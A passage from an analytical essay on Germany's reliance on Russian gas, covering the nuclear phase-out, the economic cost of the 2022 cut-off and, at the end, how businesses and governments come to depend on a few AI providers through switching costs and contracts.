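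The result depends on the assumed share of two thirds. Jarvis and colleagues, who had plant data, found a share of one sixth. Saving 113 TWh of gas would also have required deep cuts in the output of plants that heat homes and factories as well as generate electricity, because electricity-only plants burned only 70 TWh.

Komanoff was answering Paul Hockenos, a writer in Berlin, who had argued in *The Nation* that the reactor closures were not to blame. Hockenos instead blamed the German government for buying ever more Russian gas and failing to build renewables, storage, district heating and efficiency measures "fast enough to compensate for dwindling nuclear energy". Komanoff replied that wind and solar output had grown by 140% in the decade after Fukushima, and that shutting working reactors increases fossil fuel use however well a country does on renewables.

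Komanoff has the stronger argument, since Hockenos concedes that the reactors left a gap. Any extra wind and solar power that the phase-out pushed Germany to build probably displaced little fossil generation. When Jarvis and colleagues assumed that the phase-out added 30 TWh a year of renewable electricity by 2017, fossil output was only about 5 TWh a year lower. However, coal filled most of the gap, so Komanoff makes a good case that the phase-out kept Germany burning fossil fuels but a weak one that it made Germany buy Russian gas.

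### Gas as the bridge

A stronger argument for a link is that German governments planned to rely on gas while phasing out nuclear power. Clean Energy Wire, a German news service, describes a cross-party strategy of using readily available Russian gas as a "bridge" to a fully renewable system. Gas would let the country leave nuclear power by the end of 2022 and coal, preferably, by the early 2030s. OSW (2023) lists the use of gas as a transition and backup fuel among the basic assumptions of the *Energiewende*. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn blames the dependence on the decision to give up coal and nuclear power at the same time. In *Germany's Energy Fiasco* (2022), he held years of misguided strategy largely responsible for Germany's inability to stop importing Russian gas without economic chaos.

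The Moscow Times' *Reducing Dependence on Russian Gas Pushes Germany to Coal* (2014) reports a speech by Jochen Homann, head of the Federal Network Agency, who wanted coal plants to replace the closing reactors. He warned that relying on renewables alone could increase Germany's exposure to Russian gas.

For the next several years coal did roughly what Homann wanted. The law on ending coal power dates from 2020, and in 2021 coal still generated 179 TWh against 96 TWh from gas, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*. Most of the extra gas that the bridge required had not yet been needed, so it can't explain why Russian gas already made up 55% of German consumption in 2021, by BDEW's count. But the expected need for gas may explain the government's attitude, because a government that has decided to give up nuclear power and then coal has a strong motive to believe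 that gas is safe. This probably made Nord Stream 2 easier to defend, though I know of no way to measure the effect.

On paper, nuclear power could have saved by far the most gas in heating. Heat pumps typically deliver about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, so the 68 TWh of nuclear electricity lost by 2021 could have supplied some 200 TWh of heat. German households burned about 310 TWh of gas that year, most of it for heating. The potential saving was several times larger than any available in power stations. Keeping the reactors would have made electric heating cleaner and perhaps cheaper, but Germany would also have needed to replace boilers with millions of heat pumps, improve insulation and strengthen local grids. It put most of its effort into cleaning up electricity instead.

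### How the nuclear option ran out

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Germany still had three working reactors, which were legally due to close ten months later. Parliament could change the date, and did, but by then most of what a reactor needs to keep running was gone. The government gave its reasons for not keeping the reactors open in BMWK/BMUV's *Prüfung des Weiterbetriebs von Atomkraftwerken aufgrund des Ukraine-Kriegs* (2022), a review of 7 March by the economics and environment ministries. Green ministers ran both, and their party had opposed nuclear power since its founding, but the obstacles they listed were largely real.

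Fuel was the tightest constraint. The operators had planned their fuel to last until 31 December 2022 and had ordered no more. New fuel normally takes 18 to 24 months to procure, make and license, so to keep the reactors running without a break, Germany would have had to order it in the first half of 2021, at least eight months before the invasion. The ministries thought a rushed order might take 12 to 15 months, but even that would have had to be placed by the end of 2021.

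The other things needed to keep the reactors running had deteriorated less visibly. Reactors undergo a thorough safety review every ten years, and these three were due for one in 2019, but the law exempted plants that would close within three years. By January 2023 the last review would be 13 years old. Operators had let stocks of spare parts run down, and some manufacturers had lost interest in making special components for such a small market. Staff had signed early-retirement agreements. Replacing them meant recruiting at least dozens of people, some for jobs that take several years of training, and the supervising authorities had also trained few people. The operators said that an extension would be worthwhile only if it lasted at least three to five years, and they wanted the state to act as quasi-owner and bear the costs and risks.

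The three reactors that shut on 31 December 2021, less than two months before the invasion, would have been even harder to bring back. Their right to operate had lapsed, and the ministries argued that restoring it would amount to a new licence, under safety standards that no retrofit of an old reactor could meet.

The remaining option was to stretch the existing fuel by running the reactors at lower power. The ministries saw little point in this, since coal or gas plants would have to generate in the summer every kilowatt-hour that the reactors saved for the winter. With new fuel, the three reactors could produce about 30 TWh a year, but this would mostly replace coal, because gas had become so expensive that gas plants ran only when no alternative was available or when someone needed their heat. The ministries advised against an extension.

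An internal draft from the economics ministry four days earlier had been less dismissive (BMWK, 2022). Officials worried about a long cold spell in which gas plants ran at full capacity for days while households also burned more gas. Germany would then have enough power stations but possibly not enough gas to run them, and the officials wrote that keeping the reactors on until 31 March could ease the situation. Annual totals don't show this kind of shortage. If coal made up for the reactors' lower output in summer, the extension would even save some gas.

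The economist Veronika Grimm also thought that running the reactors for longer was more feasible than the ministries claimed. In her evidence to the Bundestag inquiry, *Stellungnahme im Rahmen des 2. Untersuchungsausschusses der 20. Wahlperiode* (Grimm, 2024), she recalls that the inspection company TÜV Süd saw no safety objection to running Isar 2 for longer and thought that any upgrades could be made during operation. In her modelling from autumn 2022, she assumed that the three reactors could be refuelled and their safety review completed by early 2024. They would have lowered electricity prices by roughly a tenth that year and reduced gas-fired generation. By 2027 the benefit would have shrunk, and inflexible reactors might have got in the way of renewables.

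The reactors ran on their old fuel until April 2023, at 63 to 75% of full power. *Effekte der AKW-Laufzeitverlängerung* (2023), published by the green electricity supplier Green Planet Energy, estimates that gas and coal generation each fell by about 1.2 TWh as a result.

Keeping its reactors would not have made Germany fully independent of Russia. Herold and colleagues point out that Russia supplied about a fifth of the EU's uranium in 2020 and did about a quarter of its enrichment, the step that turns uranium into usable reactor fuel. But a country can store years' worth of fuel rods, which it cannot do with gas. A modest stockpile, bought while relations were good, would have dealt with the hardest of the 2022 obstacles.

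### How much the phase-out explains

The estimates look contradictory until one sets out what each of them counts.

| Estimate | What stays open | Gas saved, TWh | Share of Russian deliveries, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Planet Energy | Last three reactors, on old fuel, to April 2023 | About 2.5 | 0.5 |
| BDEW | Last three reactors through 2023, after other savings | 6 | 1 |
| Energy Brainpool | Last three reactors through 2023 | Up to 8.7 | 1.5 |
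| Jarvis and colleagues | Reactors closed from 2011 to 2017 | About 18 a year | 3 |
| Herold and colleagues | Enough reactors to replace all electricity-only gas plants | About 70 a year | 12 |
| Komanoff | All reactors running in 2010 | About 113 a year | 20 |

The evidence best supports savings of 3% to 8% of German gas consumption, and 12% is close to the most that reactors could have saved without changes to how Germany heated its buildings. If they had saved the full 70 TWh, all of it Russian gas, Russia's share of German gas consumption in 2021 would have been about 52% instead of 55%. Even with Komanoff's figure, it would have been 49%.

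Other choices contributed more to the dependence. The two liquefied-gas terminals that companies planned but did not build would have handled roughly 200 TWh a year, almost three times the gas that the reactors could have saved in power stations. The terminals would also have helped households and factories, whose gas use the reactors could not have replaced.

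## What did the 2022 gas cut-off cost, and what limited the damage?

Russia cut Germany off gradually, holding gas back from the summer of 2021, months before it invaded Ukraine, and stopping the last direct deliveries at the end of August 2022. Gas prices therefore soared long before German households had to fear going without heat in winter. Economists still disagree about what the cut-off cost, largely because the German economy stagnated for years afterwards and gas was only one of the reasons.

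### The squeeze

In 2021, Gazprom left its German storage almost empty and withheld nearly 20% of the gas it usually piped to Europe. According to Moll and colleagues, the media hardly noticed, partly because data on gas flows were hard to get, and some commentators blamed the shortfall on technical, commercial or legal difficulties. The gas price on the Dutch exchange that serves as the European benchmark still rose, from less than €20 per megawatt-hour at the start of 2021 to close to €100 in October and close to €150 in December.

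Gazprom was one of several causes of the rise in gas prices. *The 2022 gas price shock* (Baget and Rivaud, 2026), a study from the French central bank, also lists the recovery from the pandemic, Asian demand for liquefied gas, a harsh winter and the planned closure of a large Dutch gas field.

The invasion of 24 February 2022 had little direct effect on gas flows. On 31 March President Putin decreed that Gazprom would accept payment only in roubles, which broke the contracts and threatened to undermine Western financial sanctions. Gazprom stopped supplying Poland and Bulgaria when they refused, and Russia also halted the Yamal pipeline. It then cut the flow through Nord Stream 1 to 40% in mid-June, about 20% in late July and zero on 31 August. On 26 September underwater explosions destroyed both lines of Nord Stream 1 and one of the two lines of Nord Stream 2, so Russia could no longer resume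 deliveries through Nord Stream 1.

Gas prices peaked in August 2022. *The Green Transformation and the Costs of Market Fundamentalism* (Krebs and Weber, 2025) gives an average of about €130 for that year, compared with about €20 in the years before 2021. The average then fell to €42 in 2023 and €35 in 2024.

### What economists expected

On 7 March 2022, less than two weeks into the war, Rüdiger Bachmann and eight other economists published an estimate of what would happen if Russian gas stopped at once. They expected output in the first year to be 1 to 3% lower than it would otherwise have been. Moll and Schularick were among the nine, so in their later study they were partly evaluating their own forecast.

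The group wrote the paper in ten days, using a trade model that covers 40 countries and 30 industries. The largest loss they calculated was 2.3%, which they rounded up to 3% because the model left out one way that recessions spread, in which people who pay more for heating buy less of everything else and the firms that sell to them lay off staff.

Other forecasters were far gloomier.

| Forecaster | Loss of output, % | Who paid for the work |
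|---|---|---|
| Bachmann and co-authors | 1 to 3 | No outside funder named |
| Bundesbank, the German central bank | 5.1 | Its own research |
| IMK, an economic institute | 6 | Mainly trade unions |
| Tom Krebs | 8 to 12 | The trade union federation |
| Prognos, a consultancy | 12.7 | A business association |

Michael Hüther, who heads an industry-funded institute, warned that unemployment could rise by two and a half to three million. Most academic economists in a European survey that April expected a loss of no more than 5%. Krebs also co-wrote the 2025 critique, so both sides of this argument have a stake in their own forecasts.

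### Why a little flexibility matters so much

The forecasters disagreed mostly about how far gas users could manage with less. Moll and colleagues illustrate the point with a standard production function. If output before the cut-off is 1, output afterwards is

Y = [α·g^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − α]^(σ/(σ−1))

where g is the fraction of gas left, α is the share of gas in total costs (about 1% for Germany), and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The formula assumes that the country still has all its workers and machines and uses them fully.

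If a fifth of the gas disappears, g = 0.8. With σ = 0.05, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −19, and 0.8 to the power of −19 is about 69.4. Multiplying by α gives 0.694, and adding 0.99 gives 1.684. Raising that to the power of −1/19 gives 0.973, a loss of 2.7%. As σ approaches zero, the fall in output approaches the full 20% fall in gas. At σ = 1, the formula becomes g to the power of α, and the loss is 0.2%.

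The outcome also depends heavily on how much gas is missing. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany lost Russian deliveries equal to 41% of its usual gas consumption. The last column below applies the same formula to a 41% shortfall, as if Germany had found no gas elsewhere.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Loss if 20% of gas is missing, % | Loss if 41% of gas is missing, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 41 |
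| 0.05 | 2.7 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A little flexibility keeps the cost of a modest shortage low, but it does much less against a large one. Germany needed both that flexibility and the replacement gas that kept its shortage modest. The formula also shows that an input's share of costs is a poor guide to the harm from losing it. If no substitution is possible, losing an input that makes up 1% of costs does as much damage as losing one that makes up 30%.

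Industry leaders tended to argue that σ was close to zero. They warned that if glassworks could not run on less gas, there would be fewer bottles, then less medicine, then worse hospital care. Moll and colleagues reply that importing glass stops this chain early, because it in effect also imports the gas used to make the glass.

Bachmann and co-authors offer a second check that needs no value for σ. If users cannot do without gas, they will bid up its price, and gas will take a larger share of national spending. To estimate the loss, they add half the rise in that share to the old share, then multiply by the natural logarithm of the fraction of gas imports left. For a 30% fall in gas imports, they assumed the share would quadruple from 1.2% to 4.8%, which gives (1.2% + 1.8%) × ln 0.7, a loss of about 1%. The share actually rose to around 4%, close to their assumption.

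James Hamilton, an economist known for his work on oil shocks, raised the most serious objection in a comment published with the study by Moll and colleagues. He argued that its formula keeps workers and factories fully employed, which rules out a recession by assumption. He still thought the forecast had turned out largely correct, because Germans saved gas without cutting much of their other spending. In earlier oil shocks, American drivers had paid the higher petrol prices and bought fewer cars.

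### The first winter

German gas use fell by about a fifth between July 2022 and March 2023, compared with the same months of the three previous years. The last column shows the cuts that Bachmann and a slightly different group of co-authors thought possible in early August 2022, before the flow stopped completely.

| Users | Usual use, TWh | Use in 2022–23, TWh | Reduction, % | Reduction thought possible, % |
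|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 373 | 276 | 26 | 26 |
| Households and small businesses | 339 | 281 | 17 | 16 |
| Power stations | 87 | 85 | 2 | 45 |
| Total | 799 | 642 | 20 | 25 |

Power stations saved almost no gas because Europe was short of electricity as well. Faults kept many French reactors offline, drought cut hydropower, and Germany's closure of three reactors at the end of 2021 removed another 32 TWh.

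German output fell by 0.4% in the fourth quarter of 2022, then barely changed in the first three quarters of 2023. Production in the energy-intensive branches (chemicals, metals, glass and other minerals, paper and refining) dropped by close to 20% from early 2022. These branches made up about a sixth of German industry, and output in the rest fell only slightly. Moll and colleagues found no sign that the loss of gas had brought down one industry after another, as had been feared.

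BASF limited the damage at its main site in Ludwigshafen by making much less ammonia, which takes a great deal of gas, and getting it from its American plants and other suppliers instead. Many firms did not need to replace their own production with imports. Large industrial users cut their gas use by around 15% in 2022, and most firms did so without reducing output, according to survey results reported by VoxEU.

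### Neighbours, public money and weather

Moll and colleagues attribute the limited damage mainly to the adaptability of a market economy, but their own figures are also consistent with a substantial role for other factors, including Germany's neighbours. Germany had passed much of its Russian gas on to other countries, and when the supply stopped, it passed on less. Hamilton calculated that monthly pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic metres but net imports by only about 2 billion. The countries to the south and east that had received this gas absorbed part of the loss. Others, above all the Netherlands, helped by using less gas.

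Additional imports, mostly Norwegian gas and liquefied gas landed at other countries' ports, came to 33% of usual consumption. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, credits investment since 2015 in links between the European gas networks. Germany therefore withstood the loss of its main supplier partly because others had built connections to alternative suppliers.

The government also paid to fill the storage sites. According to OSW's *Germany*, a review of the gas sector in 2022, it set aside €16.5 billion for the German gas trading hub to buy gas on the world market, and the hub bought with little regard for price. The sites were full by mid-November, but the purchases raised prices for other buyers in Europe and beyond. The government also had to nationalise Uniper, the country's largest gas importer, which faced insolvency because it had to replace cheap Russian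 gas at market prices. Krebs and Weber therefore see government action, not the price mechanism, as the main reason Germany avoided a shortage.

Hassan's other explanation is good policy, by which he mainly means help that did not discourage saving gas. In an example from Moll and colleagues, a household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year paid €500 at 5 cents each, and €2,500 for the same use when the price rose to 25 cents. A price cap of 12 cents would have cut the bill to €1,200, but the household would then have saved only 12 cents for each kilowatt-hour it did without. Germany instead paid a lump sum equal to 80% of past use multiplied by the difference between the market price and 12 cents. In this case that is 8,000 × 13 cents, or €1,040. This cut the bill to €1,460, and the household still saved 25 cents for each kilowatt-hour it did without.

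This "gas price brake" took full effect only in January 2023, so it cannot explain the savings of the previous autumn, though it did not undo them. Krebs and Weber argue that it came too late and gave industry too little protection. They report that in 2022 and 2023 the government spent only about €70 billion of the announced package of up to €200 billion.

Households began saving gas before most of them faced higher prices. Their gas use, adjusted for temperature, fell below average from March 2022, while many were still on old contracts. The federal campaign at the time had a budget of €40 million, about 50 cents per person, and promoted switching fuels more than saving. Hamilton suspects that people turned down the heating out of a sense of duty when they saw tanks rolling into Ukrainian villages. If so, the war itself prompted some of the saving, and households might have saved less if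 the cause had been a supplier's commercial dispute or technical fault.

The weather helped less than many people believe. Moll and colleagues compare 2022 with the temperatures predicted by the long-term warming trend, and find that mild weather accounts for 18 TWh of a total saving of 142 TWh, or about an eighth. Compared with the average of the previous decade, the weather's share is about a fifth. OSW gives more weight to the mild spring and autumn, which made it easier to fill the storage sites. Germany also had bad luck, because a fire closed one of the largest American export terminals for liquefied gas from June 2022 to February 2023, which kept more than 100 TWh off the world market.

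### How large was the bill?

GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022, but nearly all the growth came before the second quarter, so the annual figure is a poor measure of the cut-off's effect. Krebs and Weber compare actual output with what five German research institutes had forecast in spring 2022. They estimate that the economy lost 4.1% of output in the year to the first quarter of 2023, compared with 2.5% in the first year of the pandemic and 5.8% in the financial crisis.

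This estimate is higher than the forecast of 1 to 3%, but the two figures probably measure different things. Krebs and Weber also calculate a loss of just over 5% from a Bundesbank forecast of just over 5% growth, which makes sense only if they are measuring how far output had fallen below the forecast by the end of the year. The gap opened gradually, so the average shortfall over the year was smaller, perhaps 2 or 3%. Krebs and Weber's method also counts the whole shortfall after spring 2022 as an effect of the energy crisis, including the part caused by higher interest rates, which would make the estimate too high. On the other hand, the institutes had already allowed for some of the rise in energy prices, which would make it too low.

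Krebs and Weber have a stronger case on wages. Prices rose by 6.9% in 2022 and pay by about 3%, so real wages fell by 4%, the largest drop since records began in 1950. Output figures don't capture much of this loss. A country that makes the same quantity of goods but pays more for its imports is poorer, and Germany's bill for imported gas rose from €39 billion in all of 2021 to €61 billion in the first ten months of 2022. Bachmann and co-authors had anticipated this problem and estimated the effect on national spending as well as on output, but the later conclusion that the costs were "manageable" is based mainly on output.

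The longer-run losses are concentrated in the branches that the cut-off hit first.

| Period | Change in energy-intensive output, % | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 to December 2023 | −13.0 | Baget and Rivaud, who also count food and wood processing |
| 2022 to spring 2025 | Almost −20 | ZEW |
| February 2022 to March 2026 | −15.2 | Clean Energy Wire, from official statistics |

ZEW's *Part of Industrial Base Lost Due to Energy Crisis*, a summary of a study for a foundation that represents family businesses, says the loss may be permanent. The smaller fall in the 2026 figure, which Clean Energy Wire reported that May, does not show a broad recovery, since oil refining, one of the five branches, had grown by 24.6%, much of it since January (Chemical Processing, 2026). Energy-intensive firms employed 53,200 fewer people in March 2026 than in February 2022, a fall of 6.3%. The Federal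 Statistical Office's *Production in July 2026* (Destatis, 2026) reports that their output fell by another 1.7% in a single month.

Baget and Rivaud conclude that the shock of 2022 sped up an industrial decline that was already under way. In their statistical model of euro-area industrial production from 2005 to 2025, energy costs explain most of the fall in energy-intensive output in 2022. From the end of that year the main drag was labour costs, which rose partly because workers wanted compensation for the inflation that energy prices had helped to cause. But energy-intensive industries had been losing ground since the mid-2000s, failing to return to their earlier level after each crisis, and German exporters had been losing market share since 2017. A comparison between countries still suggests that the gas cut-off had a real effect. Energy-intensive output fell by 13% in Germany but by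 only about 5% in France and Spain, which had bought much less Russian gas.

The decline stayed within a few branches in the first winter, but four years later it had spread to the rest of industry. German industrial output was 9.5% lower in March 2026 than in February 2022. If energy-intensive branches still make up about a sixth of the total, output in the others must have fallen by about 8%. This could be a delayed cascade from the gas cut-off, as foreign suppliers permanently replaced German ones and investment dried up. But Chinese competition, weak demand and high labour costs explain it at least as well, because carmakers and machine builders use little gas.

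Krebs and Weber attribute much of the later stagnation to the government cutting back its support in 2023 because it believed the crisis was over. The economy shrank by 0.9% that year and by 0.5% in 2024. At the end of 2024 output was about 9% below the trend of the 2010s, but that gap includes the effect of the pandemic, so it does not measure the cost of the gas cut-off alone. Krebs and Weber also blame the crisis and the government's response for a doubling of support for the far-right party AfD, though they do not separate this effect from voters' other reasons.

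The cut-off probably cost Germany a few per cent of output in the first year and a larger share of workers' purchasing power, and caused a lasting loss of part of the chemical, metal and paper industries. The damage was far short of the collapse that the gloomiest forecasters expected, but worse than the mild dip in GDP suggests.

### Could Germany have stopped buying in April 2022?

Moll and colleagues argue that Germany could have stopped buying Russian gas five months before Russia cut it off. They calculate that from April to August 2022 Germany imported about 100 TWh of Russian gas that it did not re-export. At the end of the following winter it had about 160 TWh left in storage. Without the Russian gas it would still have had 60 TWh, a quarter of its storage capacity and more than the 35 TWh it had held in March 2018. Most of the 100 TWh arrived in April and May, before the June cuts.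 An embargo in April would also have given industry longer to adjust before the winter.

They regard 60 TWh as a minimum, because lower reserves would have led people to save more. Storage sites were also so full in October and November that tankers queued off the coast with gas nobody could store.

OSW disagrees. It counts the decision to keep importing until the summer among the reasons Germany got through the winter, and says that without this gas Germany would have found it much harder to fill its storage sites, if it could have filled them at all. The weather also matters more here than it did for the actual winter. Moll and colleagues estimate that a year as cold as 2021 would have raised gas use by about 61 TWh, which is all of the remaining reserve. They acknowledge that an embargo across the EU would also have pushed prices up sooner.

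Germany could probably have survived an April embargo, at a higher cost and with little gas to spare if the winter had been cold. The calculation shows that the danger was smaller than Berlin feared, but not that the fear was foolish, because in April 2022 the government did not know how the winter would turn out, how much households would save or how much gas Norway could add.

### What the fear cost

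The fear that kept Germany buying Russian gas seems to have affected its other policies too. Moll and colleagues attribute its apparently softer line on other sanctions and on support for Ukraine partly to worry that Russia would retaliate by cutting off the gas. When Putin demanded payment in roubles, European governments hesitated to tell their companies clearly whether to comply. Russia exploited the differences between its customers by cutting off some countries while offering Germany a way out of the shortage through the unused Nord Stream 2 pipeline.

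Much of Berlin's information came from companies that had chosen to rely on Russian gas. On 31 March 2022 Martin Brudermüller, the head of BASF, said in a newspaper interview that losing Russian gas could bring on Germany's worst crisis since the Second World War. Hassan compared this with BASF's statement to investors four weeks later that it was preparing substitutes for gas and could halve its gas use without halting production. He found the same gap between public warnings and statements to investors more widely. Even in the third quarter of 2022, gas supply accounted for only about 2% of the mentions of risk in German companies' calls with investors, well behind inflation. At the conference where Hassan presented this, Jason Furman, a former White House economist, recalled an oil executive who told him in 2014 that sanctions on Russia would destroy his company, then assured investors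 a week later that they would have no effect.

The wide range of forecasts also affected policy. In March, Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on a television talk show that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that did not really work. In May, his economic adviser Jörg Kukies said that nobody could ever determine whether an abrupt end to Russian gas would cost 2% or 10% of output, and that the government was therefore steering a middle course. Moll and colleagues suspect that unions and business groups paid for studies in order to create this kind of doubt. They may be too quick to question their opponents' motives, since the Bundesbank also expected a larger loss than they did. Whatever the motives, a wide range of estimates makes it easier to justify doing nothing.

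Russia earned record export revenues in 2022. Moll and colleagues call the delay in imposing sanctions a missed opportunity to help Ukraine, and leave it to historians to decide how much fear of losing gas slowed German weapons deliveries. By being cautious, Germany received Russian gas equal to about a tenth of a normal year's consumption before Russia cut off the supply anyway.

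## How do governments and companies come to depend on one AI provider?

German importers became dependent on Russian gas over decades. American businesses settled on two main AI suppliers within four years of ChatGPT's launch, and many of these businesses can cancel with little or no notice. Counting those customers is fairly easy, but finding out how many of them could leave in practice is much harder.

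### Who buys from whom

The most recent count is in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), by the lead economist at Ramp, an American company that issues corporate cards and can see what its business customers pay for. In October 2026, 56.8% of those businesses paid for at least one AI product, with 44.8% paying Anthropic, 40.6% paying OpenAI and 6.3% paying SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business.

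The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes Ramp's series, but the series is not an official statistic. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a post on the blog of FRED, the bank's data service, reports that the figures leave out free tools and AI features inside other software. A hospital that gets its AI through a software firm would therefore not be counted as any AI provider's customer.

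Two investors have surveyed larger firms, and each survey ranked a company the investor backs first. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked 100 executives at very large companies, and its *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* gives OpenAI about 56% of their spending on models. Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* points out. Menlo Ventures' *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share* ranks Anthropic first, and Menlo invests in Anthropic, according to AI CERTs' *Evolving LLM Market*. Enterprise Technology Research, a survey firm, asked about 500 respondents which models they used and planned to keep, and SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now* reports the results.

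| Source | Date | What the figure counts | OpenAI, % | Anthropic, % | Google, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Mid-2025 | Share of business use through APIs | 25 | 32 | 20 |
| a16z | Late 2025 | Share of large firms' spending on models | 56 | – | – |
| The Decoder, from the same survey | Late 2025 | Large firms using the provider in production | 78 | 44 | – |
| SaaStr | March 2026 | Firms using the provider and planning to stay | 56 | 48 | 40 |
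| Kharazian | October 2026 | US businesses on Ramp paying the provider | 40.6 | 44.8 | – |

Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things, since a firm can send most of its requests to one provider and most of its money to another. The ranking of providers also changes quickly, and an AI provider can win customers faster than any gas exporter could have in Germany. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in Ramp's data in April 2026, after quadrupling its share of businesses in a year.

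Many firms buy from both leading providers, Anthropic and OpenAI. In Kharazian's October figures, the shares of businesses paying each company add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% of businesses, or half of those paying for AI, must have paid both. The true figure is probably higher, because the same subtraction for January 2026 gives 8.6%, whereas Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reports that 16% paid both, twice the share of a year earlier. In January 2026, 79% of Anthropic's customers were also paying OpenAI.

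Paying two providers does not give a firm a backup. Ramp suggests that engineers often prefer one model while the sales team uses another, in which case each team still depends on a single provider. But switching would be easier for the firm because it already has a contract, a security review and some experience with the other provider.

Spending is far more concentrated than the customer counts suggest. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from firms on Ramp. Those businesses spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median firm. A firm at the median could probably replace its provider within days. The heavy spenders are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, so the deepest dependence in Ramp's data is not in hospitals or ministries.

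These counts do not include governments. In August 2025 the US government agreed terms with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which each offered their assistants for a dollar or less per agency, so Washington at least began with several suppliers.

Europe's dependence is clearest in the cloud market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google take 70% of European cloud revenue, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), while SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the largest European providers, take 2% each. Revenue shares don't measure computing capacity. The closest public indication of capacity is the number of very large data centres that the three American companies run in Europe, which Mobile Europe's *European cloud providers tread water in growing market* puts at more than 140.

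### What makes a customer hard to move

A customer is locked in to a supplier (lock-in) when leaving costs more than staying, even if a better or safer supplier exists. The switching cost consists of money, time and lost quality. There are few hard measurements of it for AI, so most of the evidence comes from how customers behave and what suppliers promise their investors.

A ministry that uses one model to sort permit applications has written its instructions to suit that model and has test cases showing that the results are good enough. Another model may misread instructions that the old one followed, so staff would have to rewrite them and run the tests again. Suppose the ministry pays €10,000 a month, a rival charges a fifth less, and switching would take €20,000 of staff time. The ministry would save €2,000 a month and recover the cost of switching after ten months. But leads on benchmarks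 have a half-life of only six to twelve months, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investment analyst's report. The old supplier may have caught up within those ten months, so the ministry has a good reason to stay each time it considers switching.

Customers do this work more often than that example suggests, because providers regularly retire old models and customers have to test the replacements. In October 2026, 69.5% of spending on Ramp went to the leaders' most capable model families (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra), most of which did not exist a year earlier. A customer testing its own provider's new model could test a competitor's at the same time with little extra work.

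Fine-tuning makes it harder for a customer to switch providers. The customer supplies examples of its own work, and the provider trains the model further on them. The customer keeps the examples, but the adjusted parameters stay on the provider's computers. To switch, the customer must repeat the training elsewhere, if the new provider offers it, and check the result from scratch. The customer can take the trained version with it only if the model is open-weight.

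Agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with other software, add to this dependence. PitchBook gives Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 54% of the market for business coding tools. It says the product is so deeply built into customers' compliance procedures and their pipelines for testing and releasing software that swapping the model would not dislodge it. The claim deserves some caution, because a company's investors have an interest in believing that its customers cannot leave. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes the analyst Harrison Rolfes, who says one of the hurdles Anthropic still has to clear is integrating so deeply that switching becomes almost impossible. SpaceXAI's share of Ramp's businesses rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in a single month, which also suggests some movement between providers, and Kharazian compares its coding product to Claude Code.

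Cloud companies sell many of the models, which makes adoption easy. A business with an Amazon or Google contract can add a model to its existing bill without a new tender. Anthropic earned 47% of its revenue this way in 2025 and 48% in the first nine months of 2026, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). These cloud companies offer models from several developers, so a customer can change models but still depends on the cloud company.

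Contracts bind AI customers much less than take-or-pay terms bound the gas importers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many customers can cut their use or leave with limited or no notice, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, equal to four months of revenue at the rate of the first half of the year. Anthropic carries the risk that customers buy less than expected, because it has promised cloud companies at least $475 billion and owes much of that regardless of its sales. It has begun to pass some of this risk to customers by offering lower rates to those who sign for several years, with a minimum spend and no right to cancel. If enough customers accept, AI contracts will start to look like the old gas contracts.

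Security approval can lock in a customer even if its contract lets it leave. Checking a provider for sensitive work takes time, and an organisation that has approved only one provider can't lawfully use another in the meantime. Until early 2026, Claude was the only frontier model available on the US military's classified networks. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic that February, President Trump allowed six months for the change. This was the government's estimate, and the actual work may have taken more or less time, but it is one of the few public figures for switching providers in a critical service.

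An organisation's dependence comes as much from losing staff as from its software. Once it stops doing a task by hand, it loses the people who know how, much as the German reactors lost theirs. In early 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna introduced an assistant built on OpenAI's models, which handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in the first month. A year later its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered, and Klarna was recruiting people again. It could do so because customer-service skills are common. Specialist nurses or fraud investigators would be harder to rehire.

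Customers' behaviour suggests that these ties are still fairly loose for most of them. Ramp found in early 2026 that about 4% of businesses cancelled with OpenAI each month, and about the same share cancelled with Anthropic. If every customer were equally likely to cancel each month, 39% would leave within a year, but cancellations probably cluster among firms that are only trying the product, while heavy users stay longer. Businesses are also under growing pressure to cut costs. Matt Rogers, who runs the recycling company Mill, told Axios (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026) that the risk of firms switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating", and that some open models were as good. Kharazian reports that the average price for the same amount of model input and output fell by 21% in one month.

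German households could change their gas supplier but not the source of their gas. A business that moves from OpenAI to Anthropic gets a different model from a different company, but both companies are subject to the US government.

### Which critical services would stop?

Most published evidence shows that organisations use AI, but far less shows that a service would fail without it. FRED Blog ranks the information sector first in AI adoption, with finance and insurance just behind and health care below manufacturing and retail. These rankings are based on purchases, which don't show whether a service depends on AI. A bank whose programmers write code with Claude would work more slowly if it lost access, but its customers could still pay their rent.

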